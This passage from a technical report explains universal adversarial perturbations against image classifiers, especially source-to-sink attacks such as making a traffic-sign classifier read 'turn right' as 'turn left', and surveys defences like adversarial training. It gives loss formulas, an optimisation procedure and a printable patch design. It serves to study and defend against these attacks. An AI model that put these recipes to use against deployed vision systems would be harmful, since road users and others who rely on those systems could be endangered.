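# Do Defences Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations Stop Source-to-Sink Attacks?

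## What are universal perturbations and source-to-sink attacks?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the images to which an attacker adds it. In a source-to-sink attack, the attacker chooses one class of images (the source) and one wrong label (the sink), and uses such a pattern to try to make the classifier give the sink label to source images while still labelling everything else correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences against universal perturbations, but they have tested them mostly on patterns that disturb every class. Those tests don't establish whether the defences also stop a pattern aimed at a single class, because such a pattern barely changes the averages researchers usually use to judge a defence.

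### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. GTSRB, a German benchmark for traffic-sign recognition, has 43 classes, including "turn right" and "turn left". The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. Suppose a photograph of a "turn right" sign produces a logit of 9.1 for "turn right", 7.4 for "turn left" and less for every other sign. The network classifies the sign correctly by a margin of 1.7. A change to the image that closes this margin turns the decision into "turn left", even if a person sees no difference.

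An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input designed to make a classifier output a wrong label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it outputs one particular wrong label.

A limit on size keeps the perturbation inconspicuous. The perturbation δ is an array of numbers with the same shape as the image x, and the attacked image is x + δ. The budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 10 allows the attacker to change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 110 to 130. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes 10 as a popular choice, though some experiments on selective attacks use 15. A larger budget makes an attack easier,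 so success rates measured under different budgets are not directly comparable.

### One pattern for every image

Most adversarial perturbations belong to a single image, and the attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem for the next one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one pattern can serve for nearly all images. Their definition has two conditions, given here with ε for the budget and ζ for the share of images that the attacker wants to affect:

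$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge \zeta$$

Here μ is the distribution of natural images, k̂(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, and p determines how the perturbation's size is measured (p = ∞ gives the per-pixel limit above). The left side of the second condition is the fooling ratio, the probability that the attack changes an image's label. It ignores the true label, so an image that the classifier had already misclassified still counts if its label changes.

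With a budget of 10, the patterns changed the labels that six networks gave to ImageNet's validation images in 77.8% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the network. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its validation images were not used to build the patterns. In a comparison on one network, with size measured by the overall length of the perturbation (p = 2), a universal pattern fooled the network on 85% of images, while random noise of the same length fooled it on about 10%.

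Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the gap by the geometry of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's label changes. For many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that moves the image across the boundary. These perturbations lie largely in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images, so a single small pattern can move many images across. A random direction from a 100-dimensional version of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. Such shared directions help an attacker who wants to disturb every class, but they make it harder to disturb only one, because a direction shared by images of many classes will tend to move the other classes as well.

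Universal patterns are practical for attackers because the hard computation is done beforehand, and applying the pattern then takes one addition per image. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of driving and robotics, where systems work in real time and an attacker may not have time to run an optimisation for each camera frame.

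Some physical attacks have to use the same pattern for every image. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly translucent sticker with a few printed dots on a camera lens. The sticker adds the same blurry spots to everything the camera films, so one pattern has to work from all angles and distances. In their demonstration, the classifier classified a keyboard as a computer mouse, and across five pairs of classes the sticker produced the intended wrong label in 52% of cases on average. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applies a similar idea to street signs, with the same simple sticker in the same place on every sign.

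### From all classes to one

An attacker can also choose which wrong label the network gives. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted universal perturbation as a perturbation δ that satisfies N(x + δ) = y_t for a sufficiently large set of images x, where N is the network and y_t is the attacker's chosen label. Added to images of traffic signs, such a perturbation would make the network classify stop signs, speed limits and warnings as "turn left".

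Such an attack is hard to miss. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, argue that a system which suddenly errs on every class will arouse suspicion, and they proposed a class-discriminative perturbation that harms only a chosen group of classes. Their definition splits the images into those of the attacked classes, x_t, and those of all the others, x_nt, and sets a condition for each:

$$\hat{F}(x_t+\delta) \neq \hat{F}(x_t) \ \text{for most } x_t, \qquad \hat{F}(x_{nt}+\delta) = \hat{F}(x_{nt}) \ \text{for most } x_{nt}$$

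The function F̂ gives the classifier's label, and the same budget applies as before. The two conditions conflict. Zhang and colleagues note that a perturbation always affects the other classes to some extent, so the attacker can only limit that effect.

In a source-to-sink attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) described an early version in *Label Universal Targeted Attack*. It makes a network give the chosen label to almost any image of one source class, while suppressing "leakage", the effect on images of other classes. Benz and colleagues called their version "double targeted" because the attacker chooses both the source class and the wrong label, for which they introduced the word "sink". Their main example, which this report uses throughout, is a pattern that makes a network read "turn right" as "turn left" but still read other signs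 correctly.

| Attack | Which images it should affect | Label the attacker wants | What must stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted universal | Images of every class | Any wrong label | Nothing |
| Targeted universal | Images of every class | One chosen label | Nothing |
| Class-discriminative | Images of one or more chosen classes | Any wrong label | Labels of all other classes |
| Source-to-sink | Images of the source class | The sink class | Labels of all other classes |

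The term "selective attack" covers both the class-discriminative and the source-to-sink attack. Their inventors concede that neither is strictly universal, because neither aims to fool the classifier on every class. Both are still called universal because the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. For example, a speed-limit sign and a "turn right" sign receive the same perturbation, but its effect on the classifier differs.

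This separates a selective attack from some other attacks that also depend on class. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attacker who knows the tissue class of each microscope image and adds a pattern trained for that class only to images of that class. Someone who tampers with a car's camera cannot do this, because the pattern is already in place before any sign comes into view. The camera sticker of Li and colleagues differs from a selective attack in another way. It has a source class and a chosen wrong label, but the formula they optimise contains only images of the source class, so nothing in it protects the other classes. The last column of the table is therefore a separate requirement, which the attacker has to build in deliberately.

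### Measuring the attack

Benz and colleagues measure success with two numbers. The source fooling ratio, κ_t, is the share of source images that the classifier assigns to the sink once the pattern is added. The spillover ratio, κ_nt, is the share of other images that it assigns to the sink. The attacker wants κ_t high and κ_nt low.

Suppose a test set contains 100 photographs of "turn right" signs and 2,000 of other signs, all of which the classifier initially labels correctly. The set excludes real "turn left" signs because they belong in the sink class without any attack. We then add the pattern to all 2,100 images.

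- Of the 100 "turn right" signs, the classifier reads 90 as "turn left", 4 as something else and 6 correctly. The source fooling ratio is 90/100, or 90%.
- Of the 2,000 other signs, it reads 20 as "turn left", 80 as some other wrong sign and 1,900 correctly. The spillover ratio is 20/2,000, or 1%.

The spillover ratio leaves out the 80 signs in the second group that received a wrong label other than "turn left". Accuracy on the other signs has dropped by 5 percentage points, five times the drop implied by the spillover ratio. A low κ_nt therefore shows that few images from other classes are classified as the sink, but those images may still be misclassified as something else. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on class-discriminative attacks by reporting the drop in accuracy separately for the attacked classes and for the rest. However, that measure does not record which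 wrong label an attacked image receives.

The attack makes the classifier label nine out of ten "turn right" signs as "turn left". Its ordinary fooling ratio over all 2,100 images is 194/2,100, or about 9%, which on its own makes the attack look weak.

### What the attacker knows

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows, so a claim about a defence means little unless it includes this information. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption to test a system against the worst case.

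In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks access to the target network, so they build the perturbation on a substitute and rely on it also working on the target. This case deserves attention because, as *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, someone who places a patch on roadside infrastructure may not know which model a passing vehicle runs. Ordinary universal patterns transfer fairly well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one for the network VGG-19 that had a fooling ratio of 77.8% on that network and more than 53% on each of five others.

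Selective patterns transfer less evenly. Zhang and colleagues used the network VGG-16 to build one against aircraft classes. It lowered accuracy on those classes by 69 percentage points on VGG-16, by 40 on the closely related VGG-19, and by only 2 on ResNet-50, which has a different design. Patterns built on ResNet-50 lowered accuracy on the VGG networks by 41 to 47 points, so transfer between two networks can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Any error counted as a success for these patterns, whereas a source-to-sink pattern must produce one particular label. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes targeted transfer as much harder.

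In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows what defence has been added and optimises the perturbation against the whole defended system. NIST treats this as part of the white-box setting, but an experiment can give the attacker full access to the classifier without being adaptive. For example, a tester might compute a perturbation using full access to an undefended classifier, then place a filter in front of the classifier and report that the perturbation no longer works. That result applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and later broken by stronger attacks. Its examples include one study that bypassed ten detection methods and another that circumvented 13 defences with attacks tailored to each.

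### Hardening, cleaning and detecting

One way to defend against universal perturbations is hardening, which modifies the classifier itself so that the perturbation no longer changes its prediction. The leading hardening method is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels.

Cleaning is meant to undo the perturbation before it affects the classifier's decision. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a "perturbation rectifying network" that removes the pattern from the image, and another method that works on the features, the intermediate values the classifier computes before the logits. For the traffic sign, a successful cleaner would make the "turn right" logit the highest again without causing errors on signs that the classifier already gets right.

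Detection aims to recognise perturbed images so that the system can reject them or treat them separately. The rectifying network is paired with a detector, a second classifier that labels each image as perturbed or clean.

Unlike all of these, certification provides a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget, including those nobody has thought of, can change the decision on a given image. An experiment can show only that the attacks it tested failed.

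## How is a perturbation built that moves one class and spares the others?

The simplest way to attack one class would be to compute an ordinary universal perturbation from images of that class alone, but the result harms the other classes too. In their work on class-discriminative attacks, Zhang and colleagues tried this using only images from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small colour photographs. Accuracy fell by 63.2 percentage points on those five classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95.

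Benz and colleagues saw the same effect when they also chose the wrong label in advance. On ImageNet, patterns built without regard to the other classes sent 98.0% of source images to the sink, along with 74.5% of images from other classes. On CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten classes, the figures were 99.6% and 98.7%. An attacker who wants a selective pattern therefore has to penalise changes to the other classes' labels when computing it.

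### Why the effect spreads

One explanation comes from Zhang, Benz and colleagues in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). They ran a network on an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded all the logits each time. They then measured how closely the logits of the sum followed those of each part with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's output.

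To check this measure, they first added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases.

Zhang and colleagues then added a targeted universal perturbation for the class "sea lion" to a photograph. The logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. When they added moderate random noise to the photograph instead, the logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean photograph. They conclude that a universal perturbation contains dominant features of its own, and that the image behaves like noise added to them. Untargeted universal perturbations were less dominant. With perturbations made for a single image, the photograph remained the stronger part, and the perturbation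 resembled the target class only in combination with it.

If images are only background noise to a universal pattern, an attacker should be able to build one from almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building targeted patterns from three unrelated collections of photographs and using them against ImageNet classifiers. On VGG-16, these patterns sent 73.4% to 75.1% of ImageNet test images to the chosen class, averaged over eight target classes, compared with 75.0% for patterns built from ImageNet's own training images. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background matters somewhat. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations, which centre on one photograph and one target class.

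Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, reached compatible results with a different method. They cut targeted universal patterns into patches and found that the most effective patches were also those in which a person could recognise the target class, for example from the outline of a bird. The patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas perturbations made for a single image did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

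Park and colleagues also computed patterns from images of a single class, the naive method that failed above. To test how much a network could learn about the target class from the pattern alone, they trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the added pattern, then tested those networks on ordinary images from ten classes. The networks reached 23.2% accuracy with patterns computed from all classes, 23.9% with patterns computed from one class, and 74.5% with perturbations made for individual images. By this measure, a pattern built from one class is much like any other universal pattern, which fits its tendency to affect every class.

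### What a selective pattern needs

If the image acted only as noise to the perturbation, the perturbation alone would determine the label, and no selective attack could work. A selective perturbation must change the label of source images while still letting the features of other images determine theirs.

As a simplification, suppose that a pattern changes any given logit by the same amount on every image, as it would in a purely linear classifier. The "turn right" sign from the previous section has a logit of 9.1 for "turn right" and 7.4 for "turn left". A pattern that lowers the "turn right" logit by 1 and raises the "turn left" logit by 1 changes these to 8.1 and 8.4, so the classifier now outputs "turn left". If the same pattern is added to a stop sign with a logit of 10 for "stop" and 3 for "turn left", the logits become 10 and 4, and the sign is still classified as "stop".

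Such a perturbation is hard to build because images within a class have different margins. A sharper photograph of a "turn right" sign might have a margin of 6 over "turn left". To close that margin, the attacker could lower the "turn right" logit by 3 and raise the "turn left" logit by 3.5. But a blurred speed-limit sign with a margin of only 3 over "turn left" would then also be classified as "turn left". The attacker could spare it by lowering "turn right" further and raising "turn left" less, but some source images would then end up in a third class instead of the sink. The attacker's two aims therefore conflict, because a perturbation that moves the source images with the largest margins into the sink also moves the images of other classes with the smallest margins.

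Real networks are not linear, so a pattern can change the logits of different images by different amounts, and an optimiser can exploit this. The linear approximation is still good enough for a crude attack. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, calculated a pattern for a given class directly from the network's weights, without images or iterative optimisation. It fooled ImageNet networks at rates of 34% to 51%, but a fooling rate on the attacked class does not show that the other classes were spared.

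### Separate losses for source and other images

Both selective attacks instead search for the pattern with an optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the pattern to reduce a number called the loss. The loss has one part for source images and another for images of other classes. In the source-to-sink attack, Benz and colleagues combine them as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{nt}$$

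where the weight α determines how much the other classes count. The source part is itself a sum of two terms, $\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_{t1} + \mathcal{L}_{t2}$. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of class i on the perturbed source image, and p for the label the network gave the clean image, these terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{t1} = \max\big(z_p - \max_{i \neq p} z_i,\; 0\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{t2} = \max\big(\max_{i \neq \text{sink}} z_i - z_{\text{sink}},\; -D\big)$$

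Reducing $\mathcal{L}_{t1}$ pushes the image out of its original class, and reducing $\mathcal{L}_{t2}$ pushes it into the sink. The number D sets how far the sink's logit should exceed all the others.

For the "turn right" sign with logits of 9.1 and 7.4, both terms start at 1.7. Suppose the optimiser finds a pattern that changes the logits to 8.0 for "turn right" and 8.6 for "turn left". The image is no longer classified as "turn right", so $\mathcal{L}_{t1}$ is 0 and cannot fall further, while $\mathcal{L}_{t2}$ is −0.6. If the attacker has set D to 2, the optimiser continues until "turn left" leads by 2, and then this image stops influencing the pattern.

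This limit on how far the loss can fall is called clamping. Without it, the optimiser could keep lowering the loss by making the network ever more confident about source images it already misclassifies, at the expense of the other classes. Clamping also prevents a few images that are easy to misclassify from dominating the computation.

For images of other classes, $\mathcal{L}_{nt}$ is the cross-entropy, a standard loss that is small when the network assigns a high probability to a specified label. That label is the one the network gave the clean image, so the loss rises when the perturbation lowers that label's probability.

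The class-discriminative attack works in nearly the same way. Because any wrong label will do, Zhang and colleagues need only the clamped term that pushes source images out of their original class and the cross-entropy term for the other classes. They compared this choice with alternatives on a ResNet-20 network, attacking five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Using cross-entropy for both groups lowered accuracy by 84.4 points on the attacked classes and 48.5 points on the rest. With an unclamped logit loss for the attacked classes, the drops were 85.7 and 24.1 points, and with the clamped version they were 81.9 and 10.2. Clamping therefore weakened the attack by about 4 points on the attacked classes and more than halved the damage elsewhere.

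Benz and colleagues similarly removed or replaced parts of their own loss. The table shows averages over four source-sink pairs, with ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Loss used by Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10: source fooling | CIFAR-10: spillover | ImageNet: source fooling | ImageNet: spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | 82.9% | 26.3% | 80.5% | 17.9% |
| No loss for other classes | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 74.5% |
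| No term pushing source images into the sink | 15.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| No term pushing source images out of their class | 87.6% | 35.3% | 85.0% | 27.0% |
| Cross-entropy for source images | 85.9% | 49.3% | 83.5% | 24.0% |

The loss for the other classes has by far the largest effect on spillover. The term that pushes source images out of their class matters less, because any image that enters the sink has already left its old class. Including this term still cuts spillover by about 9 points on both datasets, but it also lowers source fooling by about 5 points.

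### Computing the pattern

The source-to-sink algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an empty pattern, δ = 0.
2. Draw a small batch of training images at random, half of them from the source class and half from the other classes.
3. Add δ to every image in the batch, run the network and compute the loss.
4. Calculate how a change to each pixel of δ would affect the average loss, and adjust δ to reduce it. The network's weights do not change.
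5. Rescale δ to the budget and return to step 2.

Step 5, the projection, multiplies the pattern by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_p$. If the largest change to any pixel is 20 and the budget is 15, every value in the pattern shrinks by a quarter. Benz and colleagues ran 500 rounds and used only training images that the network already classified correctly.

The even split in step 2 prevents the other classes from outweighing the source class. With five attacked classes out of 100, a random batch would contain about 19 other images for each attacked one. When Zhang and colleagues used such batches on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the attacked classes fell by only 8.0 points. With evenly split batches it fell by 48.8 points, against 17.3 on the other classes. They got almost the same result from random batches by giving the attacked images 19 times the weight (48.2 and 19.4 points), so the result depends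 mainly on the balance between the two groups.

Akhtar and colleagues also used samples from both the source class and other classes in their 2019 attack. Its steps follow the first two moments of the gradients, roughly their average and the average of their squares.

### How selective the source-to-sink attack is

Benz and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen source-sink pairs on each of five datasets, with a budget of 15. Besides the datasets already mentioned, they used EuroSAT, which contains satellite images of ten types of land use, and YCB, which contains images of household objects for robots to handle.

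| Dataset | Networks | Average source fooling | Average spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16, ResNet-20 | 86.7%, 78.3% | 1.2%, 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, ResNet-20 | 78.6%, 81.7% | 18.8%, 24.7% |
| EuroSAT | ResNet-50, Inception-V3 | 95.9%, 94.2% | 26.6%, 30.6% |
| YCB | ResNet-50, Inception-V3 | 99.5%, 99.8% | 31.9%, 27.5% |
| ImageNet | Four networks | 73.2% to 77.2% | 13.7% to 17.6% |

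The attack works best on the traffic signs. The pattern that turns "turn right" into "turn left" succeeded on 89.0% of source images with VGG-16, and sent only 0.2% of the others to "turn left". With ResNet-20 the figures were 84.3% and 0.5%. For one pair of signs, both marking the end of a restriction, the attack succeeded on every source image, with a spillover of 1.1% on VGG-16 and 1.6% on ResNet-20. But on ResNet-20, only 53.1% of "no passing" signs were classified as the similar sign for trucks.

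Benz and colleagues suspect that traffic signs are easy to attack selectively because the images within each class look alike. This is consistent with the linear example above, since if all source images have similar margins, the attacker doesn't need a stronger perturbation to move a few with large margins. The experiments did not vary the diversity of a class while holding everything else constant, so this remains a conjecture.

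On the other datasets, the perturbations were only partly selective. They clearly singled out the source class, with a gap between source fooling and spillover of about 58 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on EuroSAT and YCB. But on EuroSAT and YCB, they also sent more than a quarter of all other images to the sink.

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the ImageNet average of about 16% amounts to about 8,000 images from the other 998 classes. A source fooling ratio of 75% amounts to about 38 images. Fewer than one in 200 of the images that the pattern sends to the sink would therefore come from the source class. How easily a monitor could notice this depends on the images a system normally receives.

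The attack becomes less precise when the attacker adds source classes. With three source classes and one sink on ImageNet, average source fooling fell to between 62.0% and 69.5%, depending on the network, and spillover rose to between 20.8% and 28.7%. Benz and colleagues also tried sending several source classes to several sinks and reported limited success.

### Trading strength for stealth

The averages above all use a weight of α = 1 for the other classes. An attacker can choose another value, and Benz and colleagues measured the effect of changing it. Their results at α = 1 match those for deer to frog on CIFAR-10 and photocopier to castle on ImageNet, so the comparison appears to use one pair per dataset.

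| Weight α | CIFAR-10: source fooling | CIFAR-10: spillover | ImageNet: source fooling | ImageNet: spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 37.8% | 94.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 28.0% | 94.0% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 15.3% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, every reduction in spillover weakens the attack considerably. On ImageNet, raising the weight from 1 to 2 more than halved the spillover, while source fooling fell by 4 percentage points, or two images out of 50. An attacker who tunes the weight can therefore do better than the published averages, at least for this pair. A defence that stops only the default version might still fail against one with less spillover.

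The required lead D and the budget ε involve similar trade-offs. As D increases, source fooling rises and then levels off, but spillover keeps rising almost in proportion. In the ImageNet budget experiment, source fooling rose sharply between ε = 2.5 and ε = 10 and levelled off at around 90%, while spillover increased more steadily. Once source fooling levels off, a stronger attack mostly harms images the attacker wanted to leave alone.

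The attacker also needs images, but not many. With 50 training images per class on ImageNet, source fooling was 50.0% and spillover only 2.9%. These rose to 86.0% and 12.5% with 250 images per class, and to 96.0% and 17.7% with 1,000. A pattern built from one class may work much better on the images used to build it than on new ones. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, class-specific patterns reduced accuracy on their own tissue class from 97.4% to 1.4% on the training images, but only to 29.8% on unseen images. The paper describes the effect on other tissue types as small. However, its loss has no term to protect them, and the CIFAR-100 result at the start of this section is a reason not to assume that such patterns spare other classes.

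### A printed version

Benz and colleagues also built a patch that an attacker can print and place in a scene. They confined the perturbation to a circle but removed the budget, so the patch could contain any colours. They optimised it against VGG-16 and tested it on ImageNet images for three source-sink pairs. The patch made the model classify 80% of hammers as hummingbirds, 92% of screwdrivers as go-karts and 96% of coffee mugs as chocolate sauce. It also made the model assign between 41.6% and 44.9% of the images of other classes to the sink.

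The patch is much less selective than the faint full-image patterns on the same network, whose spillover averaged 17.6%. Photographs of the printed patches show the source object classified as the sink and an object of another class unaffected, but these are individual demonstrations. The measured ratios better indicate how often the patch would disturb other objects.

### What the spillover ratio leaves out

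The spillover ratio counts only errors that assign the sink label, so the other classes can lose accuracy even when the ratio is low. The cross-entropy loss discourages errors that assign any other wrong label, but it may not prevent them.

A spillover close to zero does not rule out substantial damage to the other classes. When Benz and colleagues removed the loss term that pushes source images into the sink, the remaining loss was exactly that of the class-discriminative attack. With this loss, the average spillover on ImageNet with ResNet-50 was 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues used the same loss, network, dataset and budget of 15, but measured accuracy on the other classes, which fell by between 16.1 and 20.4 points. The two experiments are not identical, because Zhang and colleagues attacked groups of three classes, while Benz and colleagues attacked one class at a time.

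Class-discriminative attacks also reduce accuracy on the classes they are meant to spare, though by less. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which used ResNet-20 and a budget of 10, accuracy fell by 81.5 points on the first five classes, from 90.9% to 9.4%, and by 10.2 points on the other five, from 92.4% to 82.2%. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, accuracy fell by 48.8 points to 16.4% on the five attacked classes, and by 17.3 points to 53.1% on the rest. When the attacker chose 20 classes instead of five, the drops were 35.3 and 22.1 points, so the attack was much less selective.

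Results also depend heavily on which classes the attacker chooses. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, a pattern against large outdoor scenes lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on those classes and 12.1 on the others. A pattern against flowers produced drops of 30.8 and 24.2 points. On ImageNet, a pattern against three aircraft classes lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 78.7 points on those classes and 16.1 on the others. A pattern against three classes of space objects on VGG-16 was hardly selective, with drops of 20.0 and 18.5 points. An average over many classes can therefore hide which classes are easy to single out and which are not.

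## How does adversarial training harden a model against universal perturbations?

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as the only defence they know of that strong white-box attacks have not broken. Researchers have adapted it to universal perturbations in several ways, which differ mainly in where the training patterns come from and how often they change. The results in this section all come from untargeted attacks on every class, so they are only indirect evidence about source-to-sink attacks.

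### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on clean images. To harden a network against universal perturbations, the developer wants the average loss to stay small even under the worst single pattern within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Here N is the number of training images, y_i is the correct label of image x_i, and L is usually the cross-entropy. In the inner maximisation, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and looks for the single allowed pattern that causes the highest average loss. This maximum stands in for the universal risk, which is the highest average error that any single allowed pattern can cause. The loss replaces the error because an optimiser needs a quantity that changes smoothly. In the outer minimisation, the developer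 chooses the weights that make this maximum as small as possible.

The worst pattern changes with every weight update, which makes it hard to train against. Training involves tens of thousands of updates, and a strong universal pattern can take thousands of steps to compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate in their survey that recomputing the pattern each time can make training K + 1 times slower than normal, where K is the number of attack steps. All the methods below avoid most of this extra computation.

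### Fine-tuning on precomputed patterns

The simplest shortcut is to compute a few patterns in advance and keep them fixed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten patterns for the network VGG-F, then trained it for five more passes through the data, adding a randomly chosen pattern to each image with 50% probability. In effect, this replaced the inner maximisation with an average over ten fixed patterns.

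They then computed a new pattern against the fine-tuned network, with a budget of 10. Its fooling ratio was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure with ten new patterns gave 80.0%, and further rounds never brought the ratio below 76.2%.

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into universal patterns, to give the classifier a varied supply of patterns instead of ten examples. In each of 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, they trained a new generator against the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on that generator's patterns. After each retraining, the classifier correctly labelled nearly all images carrying the patterns it had just been trained on, so a test that reused those patterns would have made the defence look almost perfect. But the next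 generator produced patterns that fooled the classifier again. Over the 20 rounds, attack success fell by only 25% before levelling off.

In both experiments the network overfits, learning to resist the particular patterns in its training data but not universal patterns in general. An attacker can find many others. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five patterns for GoogLeNet, changing only the order of the images, no two had a similarity above 0.1, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. In their fine-tuning experiment, they kept each pattern's direction but scaled it for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because adding the same pattern at full strength to every image led to more overfitting.

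### Fictitious play

Overfitting to a fixed set of patterns can be countered by adding new patterns to the set throughout training. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues describe training as a game between a "conman", who chooses a universal pattern, and a classifier (*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, 2018). They adapt fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves.

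In round n, the conman looks for the pattern that does the most damage on average to all earlier classifiers f_0 to f_{n−1}:

$$\xi_n = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathcal{L}(f_i, D_\xi)$$

Here D_ξ is the training set with the pattern ξ added to every image. The new classifier minimises its average loss over the datasets produced so far, starting with the clean images D_0:

$$f_n = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathcal{L}(f, D_i)$$

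After training, the system would pick one of its classifiers at random for each decision. The patterns take little storage because each is a single image, but storing dozens of networks and keeping them ready for use takes a lot of memory. Pérolat and colleagues therefore train one network to approximate the collection, by minimising the average of the losses that the separate classifiers would have minimised. In each round, this network trains for several thousand steps on the patterns found so far, and an attack on it then produces the next pattern.

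The approximation gives older data more weight. After three rounds, for example, it assigns about 71% of the weight to the clean images, 21% to the first pattern and 8% to the second. The third pattern enters the loss only in the next round. This weighting helps the network stay robust to earlier patterns and accurate on clean images, but it also makes the network slow to adapt to new attacks.

The test used the latest pattern, computed after the most recent training, so the classifier had not yet trained on it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16, fictitious play produced a robust network, while ordinary training did not. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images. Fictitious play reduced clean accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, but by less than per-instance adversarial training, which gave no robustness in that experiment.

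They considered computing a new universal pattern for every batch of training images but rejected this as infeasible, because a universal pattern took several orders of magnitude longer to compute than a perturbation for one image. The next methods used weaker patterns that are much faster to compute.

### Per-instance training

Per-instance adversarial training was not designed for universal perturbations at all. It gives every image its own worst perturbation, so the maximisation moves inside the sum:

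$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The usual way to find δ_i is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It then changes each pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back to the budget, and repeats these two steps a few times. The network then trains on the perturbed image.

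Per-instance adversarial training should also protect against universal patterns, since an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image could choose the same one every time. But defending against this much stronger attacker lowers accuracy on clean images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8. An ordinary wide residual network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, but only 9.2% under a universal attack. Per-instance training with seven PGD steps raised accuracy under attack to 86.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.25%. With a single, larger step, clean accuracy was 91.42% but accuracy under attack was only 51.0%, so protection depends heavily on the strength of the perturbations used in training.

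Universal attacks on ImageNet commonly use a budget of 10, whereas Shafahi and colleagues note that a budget of 2 is often enough for per-instance perturbations to do considerable damage. When they wrote, no ImageNet classifier could resist untargeted per-instance perturbations with a budget of 10, so developers also could not use per-instance training against universal attacks of that size.

### Shared adversarial training

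A perturbation can be shared by a small group of images, which is a middle ground between one perturbation per image and one for the whole dataset. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) divide each training batch into groups called heaps and compute one perturbation for each heap. The number of images in a heap, s, is the "sharedness". A batch of 128 images has two heaps when s = 64 and 128 heaps when s = 1, which is equivalent to per-instance training.

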